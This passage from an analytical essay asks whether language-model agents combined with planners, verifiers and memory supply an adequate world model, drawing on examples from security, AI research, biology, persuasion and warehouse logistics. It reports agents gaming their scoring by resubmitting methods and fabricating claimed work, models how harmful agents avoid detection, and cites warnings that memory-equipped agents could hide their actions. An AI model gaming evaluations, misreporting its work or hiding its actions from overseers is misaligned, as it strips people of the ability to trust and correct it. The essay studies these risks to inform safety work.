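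| Improving an AI model's benchmark score | Yes, as a proxy | Partly | Moderate | Minutes to days | Yes |
| Choosing what AI research to do | No | No | High | Months to years | The time is lost |
| Screening biological candidates by computer | Partly | No | Low | Seconds to hours | Yes |
| Testing a biological effect | Usually | Mostly, if the experiment is well designed | High | Weeks to years | Often not |
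| Getting people to respond to a message | Yes | Yes, for the response itself | Low | Hours to days | Partly |
| Winning political power | Partly | Only the outcome itself | Very high | Months to years | Rarely |

Among the dangerous domains, software security resembles mathematics in having sound verifiers that are easy to run. Political strategy has almost none, and AI research and biology each include some tasks that have them and some that don't.

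### Software security

If someone suspects an input will crash a program, they can run the program on it and see. The test takes seconds and leaves nothing to repair, because the tester can restart the program. Detecting other flaws requires a more detailed specification. An online shop that shows one customer another customer's orders doesn't crash, so a verifier needs rules for who may see what.

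It is easier to verify that a program has a flaw than that it has none. A single input that makes the program fail proves the flaw exists, while ruling flaws out takes a formal proof like the ones Claude wrote for open-source libraries. Defenders can use the same tests to find flaws before attackers do, but they then have to write a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else, and get people to install it.

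The records for 2026 show both effects. By mid-November they listed more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of vulnerabilities attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4%, but the total doubled, so the number exploited doubled too. Attackers may also exploit some of this year's flaws later. However, the figures don't show that AI caused the additional attacks, and many of the newly recorded flaws were already in the software before anyone reported them.

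The low share also suggests that finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Testing a copy of the program can show that a flaw exists, but not that an intrusion into a particular organization will work. The organization may run a different version, have other protections, or have staff who notice the attempt. An attacker who fails cannot reset the organization and try again, as a tester can with a program.

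Repairs are lagging behind discovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The list marked 217 as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Of all the areas where people fear harm, software security has the soundest verifiers and the easiest to run, and a language model needs the least foresight to be useful there.

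### AI research

AI research matters here because a system that does it well might help build more capable successors. Some of this research can be scored clearly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Public benchmarks already measured each behavior.

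Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent it to a separate evaluator. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The evaluator also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

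The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 per hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of many scored attempts than for the agents having better ideas.

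The agents also looked for weaknesses in the scoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score through random variation.

A second experiment came closer to AI improving its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's score on a test of the same ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

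Even judgment about experiments can improve quickly when there is a score to aim at. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems and let them design a series of experiments, which a fixed coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same result, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.4 times the expert's efficiency.

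Results are much worse when outcomes can't be scored automatically. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. To get reliable labels, the researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only comparisons they were confident about. People agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 comparisons, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from luck. Newer models did no better in November, according to Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), which also reports two other models near chance.

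Several other tests point the same way:

- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals written by AI with papers that human researchers went on to publish in 2026. Experts who didn't know which was which found the AI proposals furthest behind in their expected chance of success. Ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the models had not spotted opportunities everyone else had missed.
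- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 papers each, following up on the work of scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often for claiming work that the agent hadn't done or for reporting numbers that contradicted its own records.
- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

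METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a similar split. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest evaluations. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

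Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this difference a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research cover only the verifiable part. In their own test, they gave an agent the research question of a recent paper, six days and $3,000 of computing, and the paper's original authors graded its work. Nature Portfolio reports scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 on two such questions. The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when its method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently.

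There is strong evidence for a gap, but less evidence about how long it will last. Two papers are a small sample, and some researchers think that tighter controls around the agent would fix part of the problem. The gap also doesn't prevent AI from speeding up research, because people can choose the direction and leave the measurable work to agents. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, from November, suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Full automation is harder, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of "No".

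This division could be dangerous if it speeds up some kinds of research more than others. An AI safety researcher can measure on a benchmark whether a model deceives people, but can't measure whether it will remain honest when it is far more capable. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, therefore expects people to keep deciding which measures are worth improving, even if AI does the improving. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on questions that are hard to check could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then believe a new system was safe when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues see a related risk that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

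AI research has good verifiers for checking whether a score has risen, but poor ones for deciding which score to raise or whether the result is safe.

### Biology

In biology, a computer can screen far more candidates than any laboratory could test, but it usually can't confirm that a candidate works. For example, a program may predict that a molecule will attach to a protein without showing what the molecule will do in a living body.

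In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, which scientists adapted for editing genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), nobody knew in early October what the system did. The agents could find the enzymes by searching databases, but learning what the enzymes do takes experiments.

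Medical research is slower still. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. A better language model can't shorten the wait to see how patients' lungs respond, and a patient who suffers a serious side effect can't go back to the start of the trial. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck but want researchers to ask whether drug testing could be made faster, for example by doing more of it on computers.

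Clinical trials have to show that a treatment is safe as well as effective, so their length overstates the delay that someone with harmful aims would face. That person would still need to test whether a biological agent behaved as predicted, because no program can confirm this nearly as reliably as Lean checks a proof. Testing requires materials, equipment and practical skill, endangers the people who do it, and gives others a chance to notice. For now, biology lacks a cheap, sound verifier for the results that matter most, although it has inexpensive filters. More accurate predictions or more automated laboratories would weaken the protection that the need for physical testing provides.

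### Persuasion and simulated people

A system could test a persuasive message before sending it by prompting a language model to play the part of the message's readers. How useful this is depends on how closely the simulated readers match real ones.

In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated versions, or "digital twins", of real Americans from detailed information about each person. In 19 studies, they asked the people and their twins the same questions. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal information helped predict how people differed from one another but did little to improve predictions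 of the average answer.

Groups are not easy to predict either. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict the distribution of a group's answers, using 20 collections of surveys and behavioral experiments. The best model scored 40.8 out of 100. Scores rose with model size, so the models of late 2026 may do better. In both studies, though, people mostly answered set questions or made choices in an experiment. Predicting how a voter will behave after months of news, arguments and conversations with friends is harder.

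As with other flawed verifiers, a search through thousands of messages would also tend to pick ones that exploited quirks of the simulated readers.

### When real attempts can replace a simulator

A system that can easily test its ideas on real people doesn't need to simulate them. For example, a charity can find out which of two fundraising emails brings in more donations by sending each to about 2,300 people and counting the donations. If 1% of recipients donate after one version and 2% after the other, a test of this size will detect the difference about four times in five, and the charity doesn't need to understand why one email works better. Advertisers have long relied on such experiments, and a language model can supply many more versions to test.

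The response count is a sound verifier of whether a message gets people to respond, but not of whether it changes their minds or is true. A reader may donate, for example, without having changed their mind about the cause. Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, so a dishonest persuader can produce claims faster than others can refute them.

Harmful attempts face a further condition, because the people on the receiving end may notice and put a stop to them. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt leads someone to shut down the whole operation. If these chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, then

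P(success before a shutdown) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failure leads to a shutdown (d) | Chance of success first, if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 91% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

An agent that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts is therefore dangerous if its failures go unnoticed, but nearly harmless if one failure in ten stops it. This is why mass fraud can be profitable even when almost everyone ignores the message. It also means defenders can reduce the danger by detecting more failed attempts, however well AI predicts people. When banks and email providers share reports of attempted fraud, each failed attempt is more likely to expose the rest. For short messages sent to large numbers of people, real responses are a cheap verifier, and detection is the main limit on such attacks.

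Political strategy allows far fewer attempts. A campaign can test its slogans on thousands of people, but it can't rerun the election to find out whether a different alliance would have won. Each decision also changes the situation for the next one, since opponents respond and allies remember broken promises. The result comes months or years later, and many other events will have influenced it. An illegal attempt to seize power would be even harder to learn from, because a conspicuous failure would put everyone on guard. An agent would have to predict how people and institutions will react, and no existing verifier can do that for it.

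## Does adding components answer the skeptic argument?

No component can reliably predict how voters will react to a broken promise, but a constraint solver can plan a trip that the language model calling it could not. Whether such components answer the skeptic argument depends on which of three claims the skeptic has in mind:

1. The weights of a language model (the numbers it learns in training) contain no adequate world model.
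2. No available combination of components supplies one for open-ended action, where nobody has listed the possible actions and their effects in advance.
3. Suitable combinations are possible, but they are slow or costly to build, or each works only in a narrow domain.

Adding components to a language model doesn't dispute the claim that its weights lack a world model. But to conclude that agents are harmless, a skeptic needs the much stronger claim that no combination of components can supply one. Hybrids have refuted that claim for domains with exact rules, and in the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents wrote the world model themselves. The claim has not been refuted for open-ended action, because no one has shown that a hybrid can predict the results of its actions across business, politics and the physical world.

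A skeptic who argues instead that these combined systems are costly and narrow has changed the conclusion, because high costs would only delay dangerous agents or confine them to some domains. Costs can also fall quickly. In 2023, people had to correct the planning domains that GPT-4 wrote. Three years later, the agents in the ARC-AGI-3 games repaired their own programs.

### Skeptics who expect hybrids to work

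Some prominent critics of language models limit their claim to the weights. In *Can an A.I. Make Plans?* (Newport, 2024), a New Yorker article, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a test that GPT-4 failed. A researcher asked it to change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 so that the total became 106. A person can look ahead and see that the total has to rise by 14, which is two more sevens, so the 4 must become a 6. Newport concluded that language models can't simulate the future in this way, and that neither larger models nor different training would fix this.

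That forecast was wrong, at least for planning problems with written rules, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's long plans show. Newport's technical reason was that a language model passes text through a fixed series of layers and can't go back to explore alternatives. But the model repeats that pass for every token, and each new token becomes part of the next input, which is how reasoning models can reject one approach and try another.

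Newport's view of the risk has held up better. In a blog post about the article, he wrote that these limits do "not necessarily" protect people from a real HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because other kinds of AI can simulate the future and developers were already connecting them to language models. He advised readers to worry less about the size of any one language model than about how cleverly developers combine different systems.

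Marcus goes further and treats successful hybrids as proof that he was right about language models. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (Marcus) discusses leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One central file has 3,167 lines and consists largely of if-then rules with 486 branch points. Marcus calls such a system neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit rules. But if-then rules aren't necessarily a world model, because they may determine what the software does next without predicting the effect.

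*Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus) describes a more relevant robot experiment at Tufts University. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a neural network combined with a planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of two vision-language-action models. The combined system also solved a four-block version it had not been trained on 78% of the time, while both vision-language-action models failed.

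If hybrids succeed because they supply what language models lack, then those gaps are no reason to think hybrids are safe. Marcus doesn't suggest otherwise. He calls the neurosymbolic approach "not a panacea" and says that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes and can't be trusted. He also notes that the Tufts researchers built their system for one purpose, while he wants a general system that can work out what each situation requires. This is close to the claim that hybrids are possible but narrow.

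The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, another skeptic of scaling, proposes a more general combination in *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026). Language models translate what people say into probabilistic programs, which describe possible situations and how likely each one is. Other software then calculates what to believe or do. He says the main pieces exist in small prototypes. He expects that probabilistic models that used to take weeks to program will increasingly take a day or less, partly because of coding agents such as Claude Code. If so, language models would reduce the work of building the components they are missing.

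Some researchers think adding such components is the wrong approach. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". He has long argued that general methods that learn using large amounts of computation eventually outperform methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. If he is right, networks will have to learn better world models. That would undermine the claim about the weights, so it wouldn't support the skeptic argument either.

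### Acting is not the same as planning

Kambhampati objects that an agent can use tools without being able to plan. An agent that can call a booking website may still make a series of calls that don't add up to a workable trip. Kambhampati and colleagues think much of the enthusiasm for agents comes from confusing the two abilities. They say some demonstrations worked only because the task had a single subgoal, or because the agent could recover from its mistakes in the test world.

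*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested language models on tasks where mistakes have greater consequences. One task was assigning hospital beds, where moving a patient leaves a dirty bed behind. The model either wrote a complete plan in advance or acted step by step with tools, in which case a single impossible action ended the attempt. In its best results, GPT-4o completed 31 of 40 solvable tasks by planning ahead and 16 by acting step by step.

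The agent could have written the same plan first and then carried it out, so having tools didn't make the tasks harder. Across all the models, only 7% of actions followed a fresh check of the current situation, although the instructions advised checking when unsure. Asking the same model to criticize each action beforehand didn't help. The researchers deliberately used older models without training in long reasoning, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the results show that adding tools can make a system worse if the language model uses them badly.

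### Could memory and self-control make language models general?

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who spent about 23 years modeling the brain, is more optimistic about adding components. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025), he calls language model agents the "single likeliest route to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He compares current language models to people who can't remember their experiences and have little executive function (the ability to plan and stay focused on a goal). He thinks adding memory and executive function could produce a system with all of a human's mental capacities.

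Herd expects the components to make one another more useful. His earlier essay *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* gives the example of an agent that fails to order a hairbrush. Executive function would first identify what went wrong. If the order didn't go through, the agent would recall its experiences with similar websites. If it couldn't find a hairbrush, it would recall cases where one appeared under another name. Memory is more helpful because the agent knows what to look for.

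This argument rests mainly on an analogy with the brain, and engineered parts may not fit together as well as evolved ones. In 2025, Herd himself thought agents were still too incompetent to manage their own memories. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem have since shown that external memory can support very long projects, but they had Lean to check their results. Most open-ended work has no comparable way to check results.

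### Moving a warehouse

Suppose a food company has to move 20,000 pallets to a new warehouse while still filling its customers' orders. If a truck carries 26 pallets, the move takes 770 loads, or 20 working days with ten trucks making four trips a day. An agent could combine a language model with these components:

| Part of the job | Component | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of pallets | Inventory database | Someone moved a pallet without scanning it |
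| Assigning loads to trucks | Constraint solver | The language model left out a customer's deadline |
| Avoiding queues at the docks | Simulator | A road closure makes all the trucks arrive together |
| Following the lease | Rules that the language model extracts and a lawyer checks | Nobody supplied the appendix that bans night deliveries |
| Keeping enough staff | No reliable predictor, but the company can ask them | Some agree to the longer commute and then resign |

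For the pallets and trucks, it hardly matters whether the language model's weights contain a world model. The database keeps the kind of record that Marcus says language models lack, and the solver does the searching that LeCun says they don't do. Adding these components may be cheap for a company that already uses such software, but a company with paper records would have to count its pallets first.

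Neither a component nor a human manager can reliably predict which employees will resign. Managers ask people, offer bonuses and arrange for temporary workers in case they guessed wrong. So the dispute depends partly on what counts as an "adequate" world model. People don't have one if it must predict everything important, yet they still move warehouses. If it only has to support plans as good as a competent manager's, an agent might manage with several partial models, some spare capacity and regular checks on progress. Researchers could test this by comparing agents with managers on the same jobs.

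### Who decides what the model includes?

Someone has to decide which facts about the warehouse matter. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, now called the frame problem. A logical description of an action must specify both what the action changes and what it leaves unchanged. With n actions and m facts, this could take up to n × m extra statements. For 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, that is up to 100,000, such as "moving a pallet doesn't change the landlord's name".

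PDDL avoids this work through a convention that a fact stays the same unless an action's description includes a change to it. Ordinary programs work in much the same way, since changing one variable leaves the others alone. But this convention can hide a mistake. If the description of moving a pallet includes only the change in its location, stacking hundreds of pallets on an upper floor will have no effect on whether the planner treats that floor as safe.

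The qualification problem, that nobody can list everything an action requires, applies here too. McCarthy's example was a potato in a car's tailpipe. It can stop the car from starting even if the car has fuel and a charged battery, but nobody would think to list a clear tailpipe as a precondition for driving.

Language models are useful here because their training text describes so many things that can go wrong. In their work on travel planning, Kambhampati and colleagues had a language model list the kinds of critic the system needed, with only light human supervision. A language model could likewise suggest checking the warehouse's floor strength, fire exits and insurance. Its list would be incomplete, but a manager's would be too. These problems alone show only that agents will sometimes make mistakes. To show that they are a barrier for hybrids, a skeptic would have to show that people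 can recognize what matters in some way that hybrids can't match.

### Separate checks can miss a shared problem

Suppose the new warehouse has a 100-kilowatt electricity supply. One verifier confirms that the refrigeration needs only 70 kilowatts, and another that the forklift chargers need only 50. Both verdicts are correct, but running the equipment together would overload the supply.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. They compare LLM-Modulo with NASA mission planning, in which each specialist can give at most a "no objection" certificate for one aspect of a plan. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. Twenty verifiers form 190 pairs, and some problems involve three or more components at once.

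A simulator of the whole site would catch the overload if it added up all the electricity use, but someone has to know that the two systems share a supply. Larger plans also take more work to check. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded settings such as customer service, but plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended settings are beyond existing approaches. The survey also reports that verification gets much harder as the number of agents grows. This supports the claim that no available combination is adequate for open-ended action, at least if "adequate" means that a verifier can check the whole plan. An agent may still succeed with a plan that nobody could have verified.

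### What if there is no second try?

The warehouse company can reschedule a truck, but it may not be able to get its old building back after ending the lease. If each of a move's five irreversible steps has a 2% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵). A generate-and-test loop helps only if it can find the mistake before the company acts.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest putting a sound validator between the agent and the world, so that an impossible action produces an error message instead of ending the attempt. They didn't test whether agents would recover after the message. The validator would need rules for what is possible, and it would still allow possible but unwise actions, such as ending the lease a week too early.

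People often deal with irreversible actions by making them easier to reverse. The company could move one aisle as a trial and pay for an extra month in the old building, and an agent could do the same, at some cost. An agent trying to do something harmful might have fewer such options, because a trial run could alert the people who would stop it. But that agent may not need to be reliable, since someone attempting sabotage might accept a 10% chance of success that would be unacceptable to a food company.

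### People still write many of the specifications

People chose the goals and rules for most of the successful hybrids. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that someone also has to write the simulators. An agent that needs expert help in every new domain isn't fully general, however well it performs with that help.

Language models are taking over some of this work, although the verifiers they write are still unreliable. Many specifications also exist already. Companies have databases, building codes set how much weight a floor must bear, and software comes with tests. An agent that can find and connect these materials needs less help than one that starts with nothing.

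An agent's dependence on people makes it harder for the agent to pursue a harmful goal of its own, but it offers little protection against deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to break into a computer system can supply the goal, choose the tools and decide which results count as success.

### Does an external world model belong to the agent?

A skeptic might reply that the planner has the world model, not the agent. Philosophers have argued about a similar question since 1980, when John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. According to the systems reply, the person doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rules and paper does. Searle responded that the person could memorize the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese.

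In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that tools can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook he always carries. They say the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so when he looks up a museum's address in it, he already believed the museum was there before he looked. By this standard, a simulator that an agent constantly consults and trusts is more plausibly part of the agent than one it used once.

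Whether the world model is in the language model's weights or in a separate program makes little difference to what an agent can do. A truck schedule works equally well either way. The proof by Richens and colleagues also applies in both cases, since it is based only on the agent's choices and doesn't show which part of the system contains the model.

Where the world model is located matters more for control, because operators can inspect, correct or disconnect an external program much more easily than part of a network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, argue that agents built around language models are safer because people can read their stored goals and predict their behavior. But external parts can change after developers test the agent. Herd warns that an agent with memory could acquire new beliefs and learn ways to hide its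 actions, even if its weights stay the same.

### Using world models to guarantee safety

The same components could also restrict what an AI system does. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues propose combining a world model with a safety specification of what must not happen and a verifier. Before the system acts, the verifier must prove that the system's behavior meets the specification, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit. For robot forklifts in the new warehouse, the specification might be that none may hit a person, and the proof would cover every situation the world model allows.

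The main objection is that a guarantee reaches only as far as its world model. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the model is right, and η the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + η

If ε is one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, such as people climbing on the shelves, the real limit is about 1%, and a stronger proof wouldn't lower it. Preventing harm to society would be even harder, because the model would have to cover how people and institutions respond.

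Supporters of the approach have partial answers. The world model can include uncertainty, for example by allowing for any floor friction within a wide range. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler, safer system when the two differ. AI can help write the model, but people would need to be able to check it.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, to develop these ideas. So far, the most convincing guarantees are for software, but in Claude's proofs for open-source libraries, the "world" was a processor with exact rules. The limit on plan length that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes suggests that comparable guarantees for open-ended agents are still a long way off.

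An agent can cause harm with a world model that is only good enough to find one plan that works. Guaranteeing safety requires a model that covers every way the system could cause the harm in question. Adding components could therefore make an agent dangerous well before they are accurate enough to prove that it is safe.
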